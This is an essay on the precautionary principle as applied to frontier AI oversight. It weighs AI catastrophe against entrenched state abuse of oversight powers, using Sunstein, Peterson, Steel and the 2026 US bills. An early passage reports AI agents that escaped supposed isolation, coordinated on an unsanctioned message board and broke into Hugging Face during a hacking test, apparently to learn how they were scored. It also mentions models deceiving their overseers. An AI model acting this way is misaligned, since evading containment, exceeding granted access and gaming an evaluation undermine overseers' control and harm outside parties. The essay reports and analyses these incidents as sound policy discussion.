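# Precautionary reasoning when both AI and the powers to oversee it could cause catastrophe

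## The choice between AI risk and the risk of state power

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which lack of proof is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. It goes back to West German environmental law of the 1970s, when lawmakers banned substances they suspected of damaging forests and seas, although the evidence was inconclusive. Governments have since applied it to food safety, public health and trade.

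The precautionary principle is hard to apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models might cause a catastrophe if nobody has the authority to inspect or stop them, but a state with that authority might turn it against its own citizens, perhaps in a way they could not undo. Both harms would be grave, and nobody can prove that either will happen.

Legislatures have the main say in whether a government should hold oversight powers and how far those powers should reach. Oversight powers are the legal powers to inspect, license, delay or stop the development or release of AI. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three substantial proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act.

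### The two feared outcomes

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for regulating frontier AI to prevent serious physical injury or the disruption of key social functions on a global scale. One of two routes to such harm that it describes is misuse, in which a person with no training designs a biological or chemical weapon with a model's help. It cites an experiment in which researchers asked a drug-discovery system for the most toxic molecules it could find. The system returned more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be at least as toxic. Someone would still have to make and deliver the substance to use it as a weapon, and the system was a narrow tool rather than a frontier model.

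The other route is loss of human control, in which a model deceives its overseers and they can no longer correct it. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought it was unclear whether models would develop this way, but that it would be rash to dismiss the possibility.

By 2026 there was more evidence. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), companies disclosed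 further cases that month of agents breaching outside systems during tests, including government websites.

None of this was a catastrophe. METR judged that the agents were mainly seeking information on how the evaluation was scored. The July break-in does show that containment failed at a leading developer and that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack nobody had asked for. A catastrophe would also require more capable agents to do something far more harmful and people to fail to halt them in time. Both are plausible, but the incident alone doesn't establish either.

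The other fear is that the government overseeing AI will abuse its power. Suppose a ministry holds up a company's license because the company's chatbot gives unflattering answers about the president. The country can correct that abuse as long as a court can order the license issued and voters can remove the president. Entrenched abuse of power is worse because it has disabled the elections, courts or other means that could end it. Overseeing AI could plausibly help a government entrench its abuse. It could make approval of a model conditional on what the model tells the public, and inspecting unreleased models would give it early knowledge of tools for surveillance and hacking. If it can halt some developers and spare others, it can also arrange for its friends to hold the strongest systems.

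There is less evidence from 2026 on this question, and it concerns who holds power over AI developers more than how that power has been used. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report that in October the White House set up a task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. By early December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, who also describe approval before release as, in effect, the Trump administration's current approach. The executive branch therefore already acts as a gatekeeper, on largely informal terms. The president's own view of the danger also changed quickly. Lau and colleagues record that Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax"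 in September, then signed a safety accord with AI executives on September 29.

A deadline for hiring auditors is not oppressive in itself, and many safety advocates would welcome it, but later officials could abuse such an arrangement. Where no statute lists the grounds for refusal, a company has reason to please the government, and an official could exploit that without building any new institution.

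### Oversight powers from mild to severe

Disclosure, the mildest of the powers, requires a developer to publish or file facts about its models. The original FRONTIER Act, the subject of Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), would have required model cards, documents that describe what a model can do and where it fails. Incident reporting adds a duty to tell the government when something has gone seriously wrong, and an audit has an outside organization check the developer's account. These measures inform the government but leave the developer free to continue its work.

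Placing government evaluators inside companies goes further, because the state no longer depends on what a developer chooses to write down. If release requires approval, a company has to wait until the government grants it. Orders to stop go furthest, since they can end a project already under way or withdraw a model that people are using. A House bill of July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, and Baeza Garcia (2026) traced it directly to the OpenAI incident in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The idea has support in both parties. Hashim and Irwin noted in October that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue."

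Anderljung and colleagues described three features of frontier AI that count against relying on mild measures alone. First, dangerous capabilities can appear without warning. A disclosure rule reveals only what the developer has already noticed, so someone must also look for capabilities the developer has missed. Second, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, which is a reason for continued monitoring and some power to withdraw it. Third, models spread, because anyone can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once the developer has posted them on the internet. An order to stop would then come too late, so only a check before release addresses this problem.

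Stronger powers also leave more room for abuse. Officials who read incident reports can leak them or use them to embarrass a company, while those who grant approvals can trade them for favors. Such trades may leave little trace, because officials can delay an approval without giving a reason. A company that will need another approval next year may do what officials want before anyone threatens it.

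### The three bills before Congress

Hashim and colleagues compared the proposals on December 4, 2026. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who tests the models and in what a company must have before releasing one.

| Bill | Stage in early December 2026 | Who tests the models | Power over release |
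|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Section-by-section summary out on November 19 | Independent verification organizations | Government can block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduction announced on December 3 | Independent verification organizations | Developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, after an outline on November 19 | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government standards; Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency orders to halt |

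Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the original FRONTIER Act in July, aiming to replace a patchwork of state laws with uniform national rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat and an original cosponsor, has since rewritten it without Obernolte's formal backing; Targeted News Service, which redistributes press releases, carried the announcement. None of the three bills would now override stronger state laws. States could therefore still address AI risks if the federal government does not, and it would not become the only authority over AI, but more authorities could misuse such powers. Florida, for example, has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

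Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a classic licensing regime. The SAFE AI Act would regulate more of what companies do internally. Its evaluators would test a model even before its developer used it internally, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, could require companies to stay within set limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues read this as allowing the office to ban fully automated AI research.

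The sponsors have tried to limit these powers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and reserves emergency authority for "a serious and immediate danger." But the draft's timetable is in tension with that promise. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders, the bill's severest power, almost at once, while most of the measures meant to accompany them would not take effect for 18 months.

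No bill has become law, and unfinished bills will lapse when a new Congress takes over in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Democrats will have enough seats to set the agenda, but well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. Any statute therefore probably needs the consent of the president whose administration would be the first to use it.

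### Weak and strong precaution

Treaties and declarations contain many versions of the precautionary principle, and what it implies for bills like these depends on the version. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. It states that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage," lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The principle therefore applies only if the threat is grave enough and the measure is worth its cost. Even then, a government can decline to act for reasons other than scientific uncertainty, including expense.

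The standard strong version of the precautionary principle came from a January 1998 meeting of 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin. Their statement covers any activity that "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if the harm is not serious. Under it, precautionary measures *should* be taken, whereas Rio only rules out one reason for delaying them. It contains no test of cost. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, so that side loses if the evidence is insufficient.

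Elements of each version appear in the debate over AI. Anderljung and colleagues built a weak form of precaution into their definition of frontier AI, which covers models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because many of the safeguards they propose must be in place before anyone knows whether the danger is real. Representative Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, comes closer to Wingspread when she says that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release. The MONITOR Act would make such a demand enforceable by barring developers from releasing a model without approval.

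### Errors, risk and uncertainty

Any regulator that judges AI models will make two kinds of mistakes. It will block some safe models (false positives) and miss some dangerous ones (false negatives). With a given test, it can usually reduce one kind only by accepting more of the other.

Suppose a regulator reviews 1,000 releases, of which 20 are dangerous, and its test flags 18 of the dangerous models and 5 percent of the 980 safe ones. The regulator then blocks 67 models, 49 of them harmless, and lets two dangerous ones through. A stricter setting catches 19 of the 20 but flags 20 percent of the safe models, which is 196. It therefore blocks 147 more harmless models to catch one more dangerous one. That may be worthwhile if a single miss could kill millions, but it clearly isn't if the typical miss is a nuisance. All forms of precaution amount to preferring false positives when a miss would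 do grave enough harm.

The arithmetic depends on the regulator being honest. If an official blocks a rival's model while knowing it is safe, a better test will not help, because the official did not misread the test. The risk of state power therefore cannot be reduced to a high rate of false positives.

It also assumes that somebody knows the figures. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the possible outcomes have known probabilities, from what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, where the possible outcomes are known but no probabilities can be assigned to them. Roulette is an example of risk, as, roughly, is life insurance. Frontier AI looks much more like Knightian uncertainty. There is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to compute a rate, and the July break-in, though alarming, does not provide one. Political history offers more cases, since many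 governments have dismantled their own courts and elections. But none of them controlled AI systems this strong when they did so, and it is hard to say how far the old frequencies still apply.

Many decision theorists would dispute this description. They argue that a person can always state a degree of belief, and that someone who refuses to name a probability still reveals something like one by choosing. This objection has force, and it will matter later in deciding how much weight to give the worst case. But it gives two legislators no reason to name the same number. One might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and the chance of entrenched abuse at 1 percent, while the other might reverse the figures (both pairs are again invented), and no current data would force either to change their estimates.

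### Granting and withholding as the cautious choice

Precautionary reasoning can support granting the government powers to oversee AI. Frontier AI could cause catastrophic and perhaps irreversible harm, so under the Rio formula a legislature should not wait for proof, and inaction is the riskier choice. Schiff (2026) made a similar argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, two and a half months before announcing the MONITOR Act. He cited agents that had escaped their developers' control and Congress's failure to regulate social media in time.

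Caution can equally recommend withholding oversight powers. The new and dangerous activity is then creating a state power over a technology that may become part of much of economic and political life, and the possible harm is a government that nobody can remove. Lack of proof that officials will abuse the power is no reason to postpone protection, and the surest protection is never to create the power. The Wingspread version would require the sponsors of the three bills to show that no future administration will misuse the powers they create. They cannot show this, just as a developer cannot show that no future model will escape control.

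The precautionary arguments against AI and against state power have the same form and differ only in which activity they treat as the threat. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected to the precautionary principle in general on these grounds. The two arguments are most symmetrical when the choice is all or nothing. But a legislature can also require incident reports without requiring licenses, or allow emergency orders that expire unless a court renews them. A cautious person on either side might prefer such measures to either extreme.

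Intermediate measures reduce the conflict without removing it, because the speed, secrecy and wide reach that make a power effective against a dangerous model also make it useful to an abusive government. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a well-balanced regime would be hard to design, and warned of overregulation and stifled innovation as well as of moving too slowly. Entrenched abuse is another risk of overregulation, and a much more serious one than stifled innovation. An industry that regulators have held back can recover under better rules as long as someone can still change them, but entrenched abuse could leave nobody able to do so.

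## Why the precautionary principle argues for both sides

Sunstein (2002) argued in *The Paralyzing Principle* that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because anyone who applies it consistently must reject every course of action, including doing nothing. He did not object to weak versions such as the Rio Declaration's. People routinely pay to avoid harms that are far from certain, for instance when they buy smoke detectors, and governments may do the same. He objected to the view that governments must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He assumed that a risk needs some scientific plausibility to count, since the view would otherwise be too easy to refute. But he required very little plausibility, and the presumption favors strict regulation for any risk that meets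 this threshold.

### Sunstein's argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The strong principle forbids any step that carries a plausible risk of serious harm.
2. Every option, including inaction, carries such a risk.
3. Therefore the principle forbids every option.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the principle has to reject one of them. The first premise is a slightly generous reading of the principle, since the Wingspread statement does not require the harm to be serious. The second is an empirical claim, which Sunstein supported by describing several ways regulation can itself cause deaths.

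Regulation can deprive people of benefits. Long testing before a drug goes on sale protects patients from bad drugs, but some patients may die waiting for a good one. A ban on genetically modified crops might prevent ecological damage but also deny poor countries cheaper, healthier food. Regulation can also create or increase other risks, called countervailing risks. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Regulation also costs money, which can harm health because poorer people tend to be less healthy. When Sunstein wrote, estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one additional death ranged from $7 million to $50 million.

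His arsenic example uses these figures. The Clinton administration wanted to lower the limit on arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit was causing more than 100 deaths a year, but the new one might save as few as six people. It would also cost over $200 million a year, and that expense would cause about four deaths if it takes $50 million to cause one, or nearly 30 if it takes $7 million. The stricter limit might therefore save 100 people and kill four, or save six and kill nearly 30. Someone can reach a decision by weighing these possibilities, but not by asking only whether an option carries a plausible risk of death, because both options do.

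The link between spending and deaths is the weakest part of the case. Sunstein acknowledged that researchers dispute it, and relied only on the fact that reasonable people believe in it. If that is enough, every expensive policy is a threat to life, and the second premise becomes too easy to satisfy. Lost benefits and countervailing risks support the premise better, because someone can usually describe how the harm would happen.

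A common reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* takes from Alan Randall, is that Sunstein attacked a straw man. On this view, Sunstein assumed that even minor risks can trigger the principle, although most versions mention severe dangers. He also assumed that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal, but histories of early warnings that governments ignored suggest they usually are not.

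The point about severity helps with many of Sunstein's examples but not with AI, where both feared outcomes are catastrophic. The point about balance is better, although Sunstein's argument requires only that each risk be large enough to trigger the principle, not that the two be equal. If one risk is much larger, a sensible government will act on that one, and Sunstein agreed that it should. But it then has to estimate and compare the two risks, and the strong principle was attractive largely because it seemed to make that unnecessary.

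### A law requiring approval before release

The MONITOR Act would require such approval. If Congress rejects the bill, a developer may release a model that leads to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. If Congress passes it, officials may use approvals to entrench themselves, or may delay a model that would have helped doctors find a treatment. All of these risks meet Sunstein's low bar, so the principle forbids both rejecting the bill and passing it.

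The strong precautionary principle also rules out a milder law. If Congress requires only incident reports, the government still cannot stop a dangerous release, and it gains information that it could misuse. Both dangers may be tolerable, and the danger of misuse is probably much smaller than under a licensing law, but the strong principle counts any plausible risk, whatever its size.

One way to avoid the conflict is to deny that the principle covers abuse of power, since the Wingspread statement mentions only human health and the environment, not elections. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell 2004) examines a similar conflict between harm to health and harm to the environment. It rewrites the statement to require precautions when an activity threatens harm to "______". The principle may favor genetically modified crops that relieve hunger if the blank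 is filled with "human health", but oppose them if it is filled with "the environment". Accepting both versions brings back the original conflict, and accepting only one means having already decided which harm matters more.

With AI, too, a principle about physical safety supports the approval law while a principle about political liberty opposes it, and a legislator can't use either one to rank them. Separating safety from liberty is also artificial, since governments that nobody could remove have killed very large numbers of people. A plausible risk of entrenched abuse is therefore also a plausible risk to human health.

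Wingspread's drafters foresaw part of this problem. Their full statement, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, also calls for an open and democratic process that considers every alternative, including no action. A legislature that followed this advice would at least discuss both dangers, but it would still need another basis for choosing between them.

### What each side might overlook

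Sunstein argues that many people find the strong principle helpful, even if it forbids everything, because they notice only some of the risks, and the principle seems to give a clear answer about those. He drew on several findings from psychology. People feel losses more keenly than equal gains (loss aversion), so they give more weight to the harm a new technology might do than to the benefits they might miss without it. They judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), which is one reason they worry about air travel and pay little attention to heat waves. And they often react to how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how likely it is (probability neglect). During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, people took precautions, including extra driving, some of which very likely put them in more danger.

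Sunstein was writing about environmental and health risks, so applying his explanation to AI is conjecture, but it does suggest which risk each camp would tend to miss. An AI specialist who has spent months reading about agents breaking out of tests can easily picture the next escape. An official who delays a license without giving a reason is harder to picture, and the specialist may assume that a regulator will do what its statute intends. Sunstein also described a mistaken belief that nature is benign, which leads people to underrate natural dangers. A belief that regulators are benign would lead people to underrate the dangers of regulators in much the same way.

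A civil libertarian is likely to have the opposite blind spot. They can easily recall secret surveillance programs and emergency powers that outlasted their emergencies, but there is no past AI catastrophe to remember. They may also be so frightened by the idea of a police state equipped with AI that they never ask how likely this bill is to produce one.

Loss aversion depends on what people take as the starting point. Someone who starts from a country without AI licensing will see the power to license AI as a loss of liberty and a prevented catastrophe as only a gain. Someone who starts from a world in which people control their machines will see each more capable model as threatening the loss of that control. Either starting point can mislead. The White House already acts as an informal gatekeeper, so a statute that listed the grounds for refusing a release might reduce officials' discretion.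 A civil libertarian who compares such a statute with no oversight at all will miss this.

These biases do not prove that either fear is mistaken. The July break-in at Hugging Face is memorable, but it is also evidence, and so is the record of governments that dismantled their own courts. Overcoming the biases would not settle the matter either. If the AI specialist and the civil libertarian each saw the other's danger clearly, the strong principle would no longer give either of them any guidance.

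Sunstein considered a more modest defense of the principle, that it corrects officials' habit of neglecting remote or long-term risks. He granted that this is sometimes right, but pointed out that the same values can be at stake on both sides of a decision, and that the interests on the other side may be just as neglected. Both problems arise with AI. Legislators may well neglect a catastrophe that has never happened, but after a frightening incident they may also neglect what a hastily written emergency power will permit ten years later.

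### Manson's catastrophe principle

In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every version of the principle has three parts. The damage condition describes the harm an activity might do, the knowledge condition specifies how much evidence is needed that the activity would cause that harm, and the remedy states what to do. Versions differ in how they fill in these parts. Turner and Hartzell report that Manson was especially critical of what he called the catastrophe principle, which requires the remedy if the harm would be catastrophic and there is any possibility that the activity will cause it.

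Manson compared this with Pascal's Wager. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they think he is unlikely to exist, since they give up little by believing and might suffer eternally if they do not. The standard objection is that a different god might reward people who follow the evidence and punish those who believe out of self-interest, in which case Pascal's advice would lead to the eternal suffering he wanted to avoid. Similarly, any precaution might end in catastrophe. In Manson's example, cuts in greenhouse gas emissions might cause a worldwide depression, which might bring militarist regimes to power, which might start a nuclear war.

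In the wager, the expected loss from an option is the probability of disaster multiplied by the size of the loss. If the loss is infinite, the expected loss is infinite for any probability above zero, so a chance of one in a billion counts as much as a chance of one in two. If both options carry some chance of an infinite loss, both have an infinite expected loss, and nobody can say which is worse.

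In *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a workshop draft on climate policy, Rendall (2017) replied that even human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss. If *L* is finite, probabilities matter again. Raising emissions might ruin the planet through a well-understood mechanism, while cutting them might do so only in a far-fetched scenario. Rendall therefore thought that the case for strong action on climate change survives the objection.

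That reply is convincing for the climate but less helpful for AI. Officials have abused other licensing powers, so they could abuse a power to license AI without a chain of unlikely events. The loss-of-control story also includes a mechanism. A legislator who takes Rendall's advice must therefore compare two serious probabilities, with no agreed way to estimate either.

Manson's objection and Sunstein's also call for different answers. Manson showed that a bare possibility of harm cannot be enough to justify precaution, because bare possibilities are everywhere. Requiring more evidence answers that objection. Sunstein claimed that there are often *real* risks on both sides, and requiring more evidence helps with that only if the evidence for one of them turns out to be too weak.

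### A threshold of plausibility

Most defenders of the principle do require more evidence. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a restricted form of the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, and he applies it only to outcomes that are in some sense "realistic." Others propose a *de minimis* threshold, a level of risk below which a decision-maker may ignore a danger. These limits rule out Pascal's other gods and most of the scenarios Manson had in mind.

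The threshold is harder to set. David Resnik's version of the principle, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, requires scientific arguments for taking the threat seriously. These might rest on precedent, analogy or how well the threat fits with what people already know. Both AI dangers meet this standard. Loss of control does because of how agents have behaved in tests, and entrenched abuse does because it has many precedents.

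Turner and Hartzell saw a further difficulty, which they called the threshold problem. Manson's objection returns if the threshold is too low, but if it is too high, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain dangers it was meant to address. They agreed with Manson that the principle needs clear terms, but doubted that anyone could supply them. They thought each attempt to make the principle more precise also makes it less plausible, and suspected that its appeal depends on its vagueness.

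In the earlier example, one legislator put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and of entrenched abuse at 1 percent, while the other reversed these invented figures. Setting a probability threshold for the precautionary principle does not settle their disagreement. With a threshold of 0.5 percent, both dangers count for both legislators, and neither gets an answer. With a threshold of 20 percent, neither danger counts and the principle does not apply. With a threshold of 5 percent, the first legislator should grant oversight powers and the second should withhold them, because each counts only the danger they already thought more likely.

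A legislature also cannot fix this by requiring less evidence when the potential harm is worse. That policy is reasonable when one danger is catastrophic and the other is a nuisance, but when both could be catastrophic, it means less evidence is needed to act against either one.

The philosopher Daniel Steel, who defends precaution, concluded in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that applying the principle only to harms that reach a threshold does not prevent contradiction. The precaution itself may cause harm that reaches the threshold, and the principle then recommends both taking the precaution and not taking it.

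Exempting small risks creates its own problems. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* observes that, without some such exemption, the tiniest increase in the risk of catastrophe could outweigh any benefit. It then offers a proof that two natural kinds of exemption each violate a condition that a good rule for choosing between risky policies should satisfy. A simple example shows part of the problem. If each new model adds a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe (an invented figure) and a regulator ignores any increase that small, the total chance after 100 releases is nearly 10 percent, yet the regulator has never had a reason to object. A legislature that ignores small additions to the government's powers can make the same mistake.

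### Peterson's proof and Boyer-Kassem's reply

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published what he took to be a proof that the precautionary principle is incoherent. He argued that nobody can combine it with other conditions that any rational chooser should accept, whereas Sunstein argued that it condemns every option. The version Peterson criticized already included a threshold, so his argument did not rely on far-fetched possibilities.

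Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, set out the argument and then criticized it. Peterson imagined someone choosing between acts whose possible outcomes are known. Some outcomes are "fatal," which here means bad enough to call for precaution. The person cannot put numbers on the outcomes' probabilities but can rank them as more or less likely. Peterson's strongest result combines four conditions:

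- **Precaution.** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, choose the other. This applies only if the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- **Trade-offs.** If a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it. Peterson called this the Archimedean condition.
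- **Dominance.** If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever the world is like, do not prefer the other.
- **Total order.** The person can rank all acts, and the rankings do not run in a circle.

Peterson proved that these four conditions contradict one another. He found the three other than precaution reasonable, so he rejected precaution as a rule for choosing what to do. He repeated this conclusion for a wider audience in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (Peterson 2007). He did allow that precaution might guide what people believe.

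Boyer-Kassem accepted the logic of Peterson's argument but disputed its assumptions. Peterson's framework requires a complete list of possible outcomes, but many writers think precaution matters most when the list is incomplete. Nobody who first used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators listed ozone damage as a possible outcome. Similarly, before July 2026, a developer planning a hacking test might well not have listed anything like the Hugging Face break-in.

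Boyer-Kassem argued that the condition about trade-offs was unfair to the principle. Suppose someone has a 25 percent chance each of winning 10, winning 5, losing 5 and losing 10. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from the largest win to the smaller one makes the gamble worse, and moving 10 points from the largest loss to the smaller one makes up for it exactly. This kind of trade-off is sensible with money. But people who believe in precaution often hold that some outcomes are so terrible that no ordinary benefit can compensate for them. They reject such trade-offs from the outset, so it is no surprise that their view contradicts a condition that requires them.

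Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection was that Peterson's precaution condition depends only on the single most likely fatal outcome of each act. In the example, a repair team can approach a leaking nuclear reactor in two ways. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first method kills the team in five different situations, each with a probability of about 9 percent, and that the second kills it in one situation with a probability of 20 percent. The first method is more dangerous, since its total risk is about 45 percent. But Peterson's condition favors it because 9 percent is lower than 20 percent, a result no advocate of precaution would accept.

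This last objection seems decisive against Peterson's version of the principle, and it applies in practice to AI. There are several ways a model might cause a catastrophe and several ways a government might entrench itself. Comparing only the most likely of each could favor the more dangerous policy.

Peterson replied that the objection about trade-offs was probably the most important, and Boyer-Kassem (2017) answered that nobody had yet shown the principle to be incoherent. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, a later paper on the exchange, relaxed Peterson's assumptions so that people need not be able to say which of any two outcomes is more likely. Boyer-Kassem offered the principle's coherence only as a conjecture.

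Even if Boyer-Kassem is entirely right, that does not settle the choice about AI. A legislator who refuses to trade catastrophes against ordinary benefits will put catastrophes first, but here either choice could lead to one. Peterson's condition is no more useful, because it applies only when the fatal outcomes are equally bad and one is clearly more likely. Few people could say with confidence that an AI catastrophe and entrenched abuse of oversight powers are equally bad, and there is no agreement on which is more likely, so the condition does not apply here, whether or not it is coherent.

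### Remedies that pass their own test

Steel answered the charge of incoherence by examining the remedy more closely, but first he rejected two easier replies. One, from Per Sandin, is that a precaution is always relative to a particular danger. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is guarding against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel objected that there is no good reason to leave a plausible and serious side effect out of the decision. The same objection applies to a hearing on AI safety that postpones all questions about the abuse of power.

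The other reply is that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it. This could break the tie, but it would count against the regulation that most defenders of precaution want. As Steel pointed out, regulating is itself an act of government. Any harm from the regulation therefore falls under the government's stronger duty, while protecting people from AI falls under its weaker one.

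Steel replaced them with a requirement of proportionality, which has two parts. A review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes these as consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that a version of the principle not recommend against the same precaution it recommends. Efficiency requires people to prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

Steel has discussed a version of the precautionary principle that requires phasing out or significantly restricting an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it can lead to catastrophe. Applied to the release of frontier AI, this version supports restrictions, and a legislature might choose an open-ended power to refuse approval on any ground. But that power could also lead, by a plausible mechanism, to entrenched abuse. The proposal for an open-ended power therefore fails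 the test of consistency, because the same version of the principle that supports it also recommends restricting it.

Withholding all oversight powers fails for the same reason. If the danger to guard against is the growth of state power, the remedy is to leave AI developers alone, and there is a plausible mechanism by which that could lead to catastrophe. So even when both dangers pass the threshold, consistency rules out the extreme remedies on each side, and nobody has to judge which catastrophe is more likely.

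The test offers less help with the measures that lie between them. Incident reporting probably passes, since it is hard to describe how a government could entrench itself with incident reports alone. But reporting may do little to prevent a catastrophe. A power to block releases would do more, but whether it passes depends on how easily officials could use it for other purposes. A legislature could try to limit this power by listing the grounds for refusal and letting courts make the final decision. If no power is both strong enough to stop a dangerous model and limited enough to pass, Steel's requirement leaves the legislature with only weak measures and no assurance that they will be enough.

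Turner and Hartzell pointed out that a precaution need not be a ban. People can abstain from an activity, make harm less likely, limit the harm that occurs, or arrange in advance to repair it. For AI, this might mean not releasing a model, testing it first, giving only a few users access, or setting aside money for victims. A legislature can likewise decline to create a state power, require a judge's consent for each use, limit it to the largest models, or compensate companies that officials have treated unfairly. The same law can include precautions against both AI and state power, which removes some of the contradiction. However, repair is of little use against the worst outcomes, since there may be nobody left to pay or no court left to order payment.

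Turner and Hartzell were less hopeful about choosing among these measures. If the principle sets no limit on cost, people can always think of one more precaution. If it requires cost-effective measures, as Rio does, identifying them takes much of the knowledge that people lacked when they called for precaution. The less evidence the principle requires before it applies, the less people will know about which remedy works.

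Steel's requirement has the same weakness. It depends on the facts about whether a remedy might itself lead to catastrophe, and for AI oversight much of the evidence concerns courts and legislatures rather than models. An emergency order that expires after 30 days meets the requirement only if there is good reason to think judges would enforce the deadline against a president who wanted to ignore it.

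## Counting the risks that a remedy creates

Steel's requirement rejects a remedy that could itself lead to catastrophe, but a legislature also has to compare remedies that add a little danger with remedies that add a lot. John Graham, a risk analyst, and Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar, proposed a way to do this in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a book of case studies on health and the environment. They wanted analysts to estimate how much a protective measure reduces the danger that prompted it (the target risk) and how much it increases other dangers (countervailing risks). The aim is to reduce overall risk, even if that means tolerating more of the target risk.

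Airbags show why the size of each risk matters. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cited federal figures from 1997. Driver's-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, about one death for every 79 lives saved. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, about one death for every five lives saved. A car with either kind of airbag, or with none, carries a plausible risk of death, so the strong precautionary principle forbids all three options. The figures show that the driver's-side airbag was an excellent measure and the passenger-side airbag a much more doubtful one.

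Wiener took the word "iatrogenic" from medicine, where it describes harm caused by medical care. Harvard researchers who examined more than 30,000 hospital records in New York State found that care had injured patients in 3.7 percent of hospital stays, and that about one in seven of those injuries was fatal. Doctors could treat almost no one if they refused to risk any harm, but ignoring side effects would kill patients needlessly. Wiener wanted regulators to seek the greatest net reduction in danger, counting the danger a measure adds as well as the danger it removes. He also wanted them to keep down the combined burden of analysis and of the mistakes that more analysis would have prevented.

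Analysis has to stop somewhere, because every measure has further effects. In Manson's example, a cut in emissions leads by several steps to nuclear war. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, suggested studying a side effect only if the likely improvement in the decision justifies the cost and delay. Graham and Wiener also set aside the deaths that regulation may cause simply by being expensive, since any government spending could have that effect. Similarly, almost any growth in government, even a better tax office, gives a would-be dictator slightly more power. An analysis of AI oversight should concentrate on dangers specific to that oversight, such as officials deciding what chatbots may tell the public.

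### Four kinds of countervailing risk

Graham and Wiener classified countervailing risks by whether they fall on the same people as the target risk and whether they involve the same kind of harm. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of their book by the legal scholar Daniel Esty, sets out the four resulting types (Esty 1996).

A **risk offset** occurs when a remedy creates the same kind of harm, to the same people, as the risk it was meant to reduce. When the US government banned cyclamates, a family of artificial sweeteners, because of evidence that they caused cancer, consumers turned to saccharin, which tests also linked to cancer. AI oversight could do the same if a regulator kept copies of unreleased models for testing. Thieves would have another place to steal the models from, and a theft could expose the public to the misuse that the testing was supposed to prevent.

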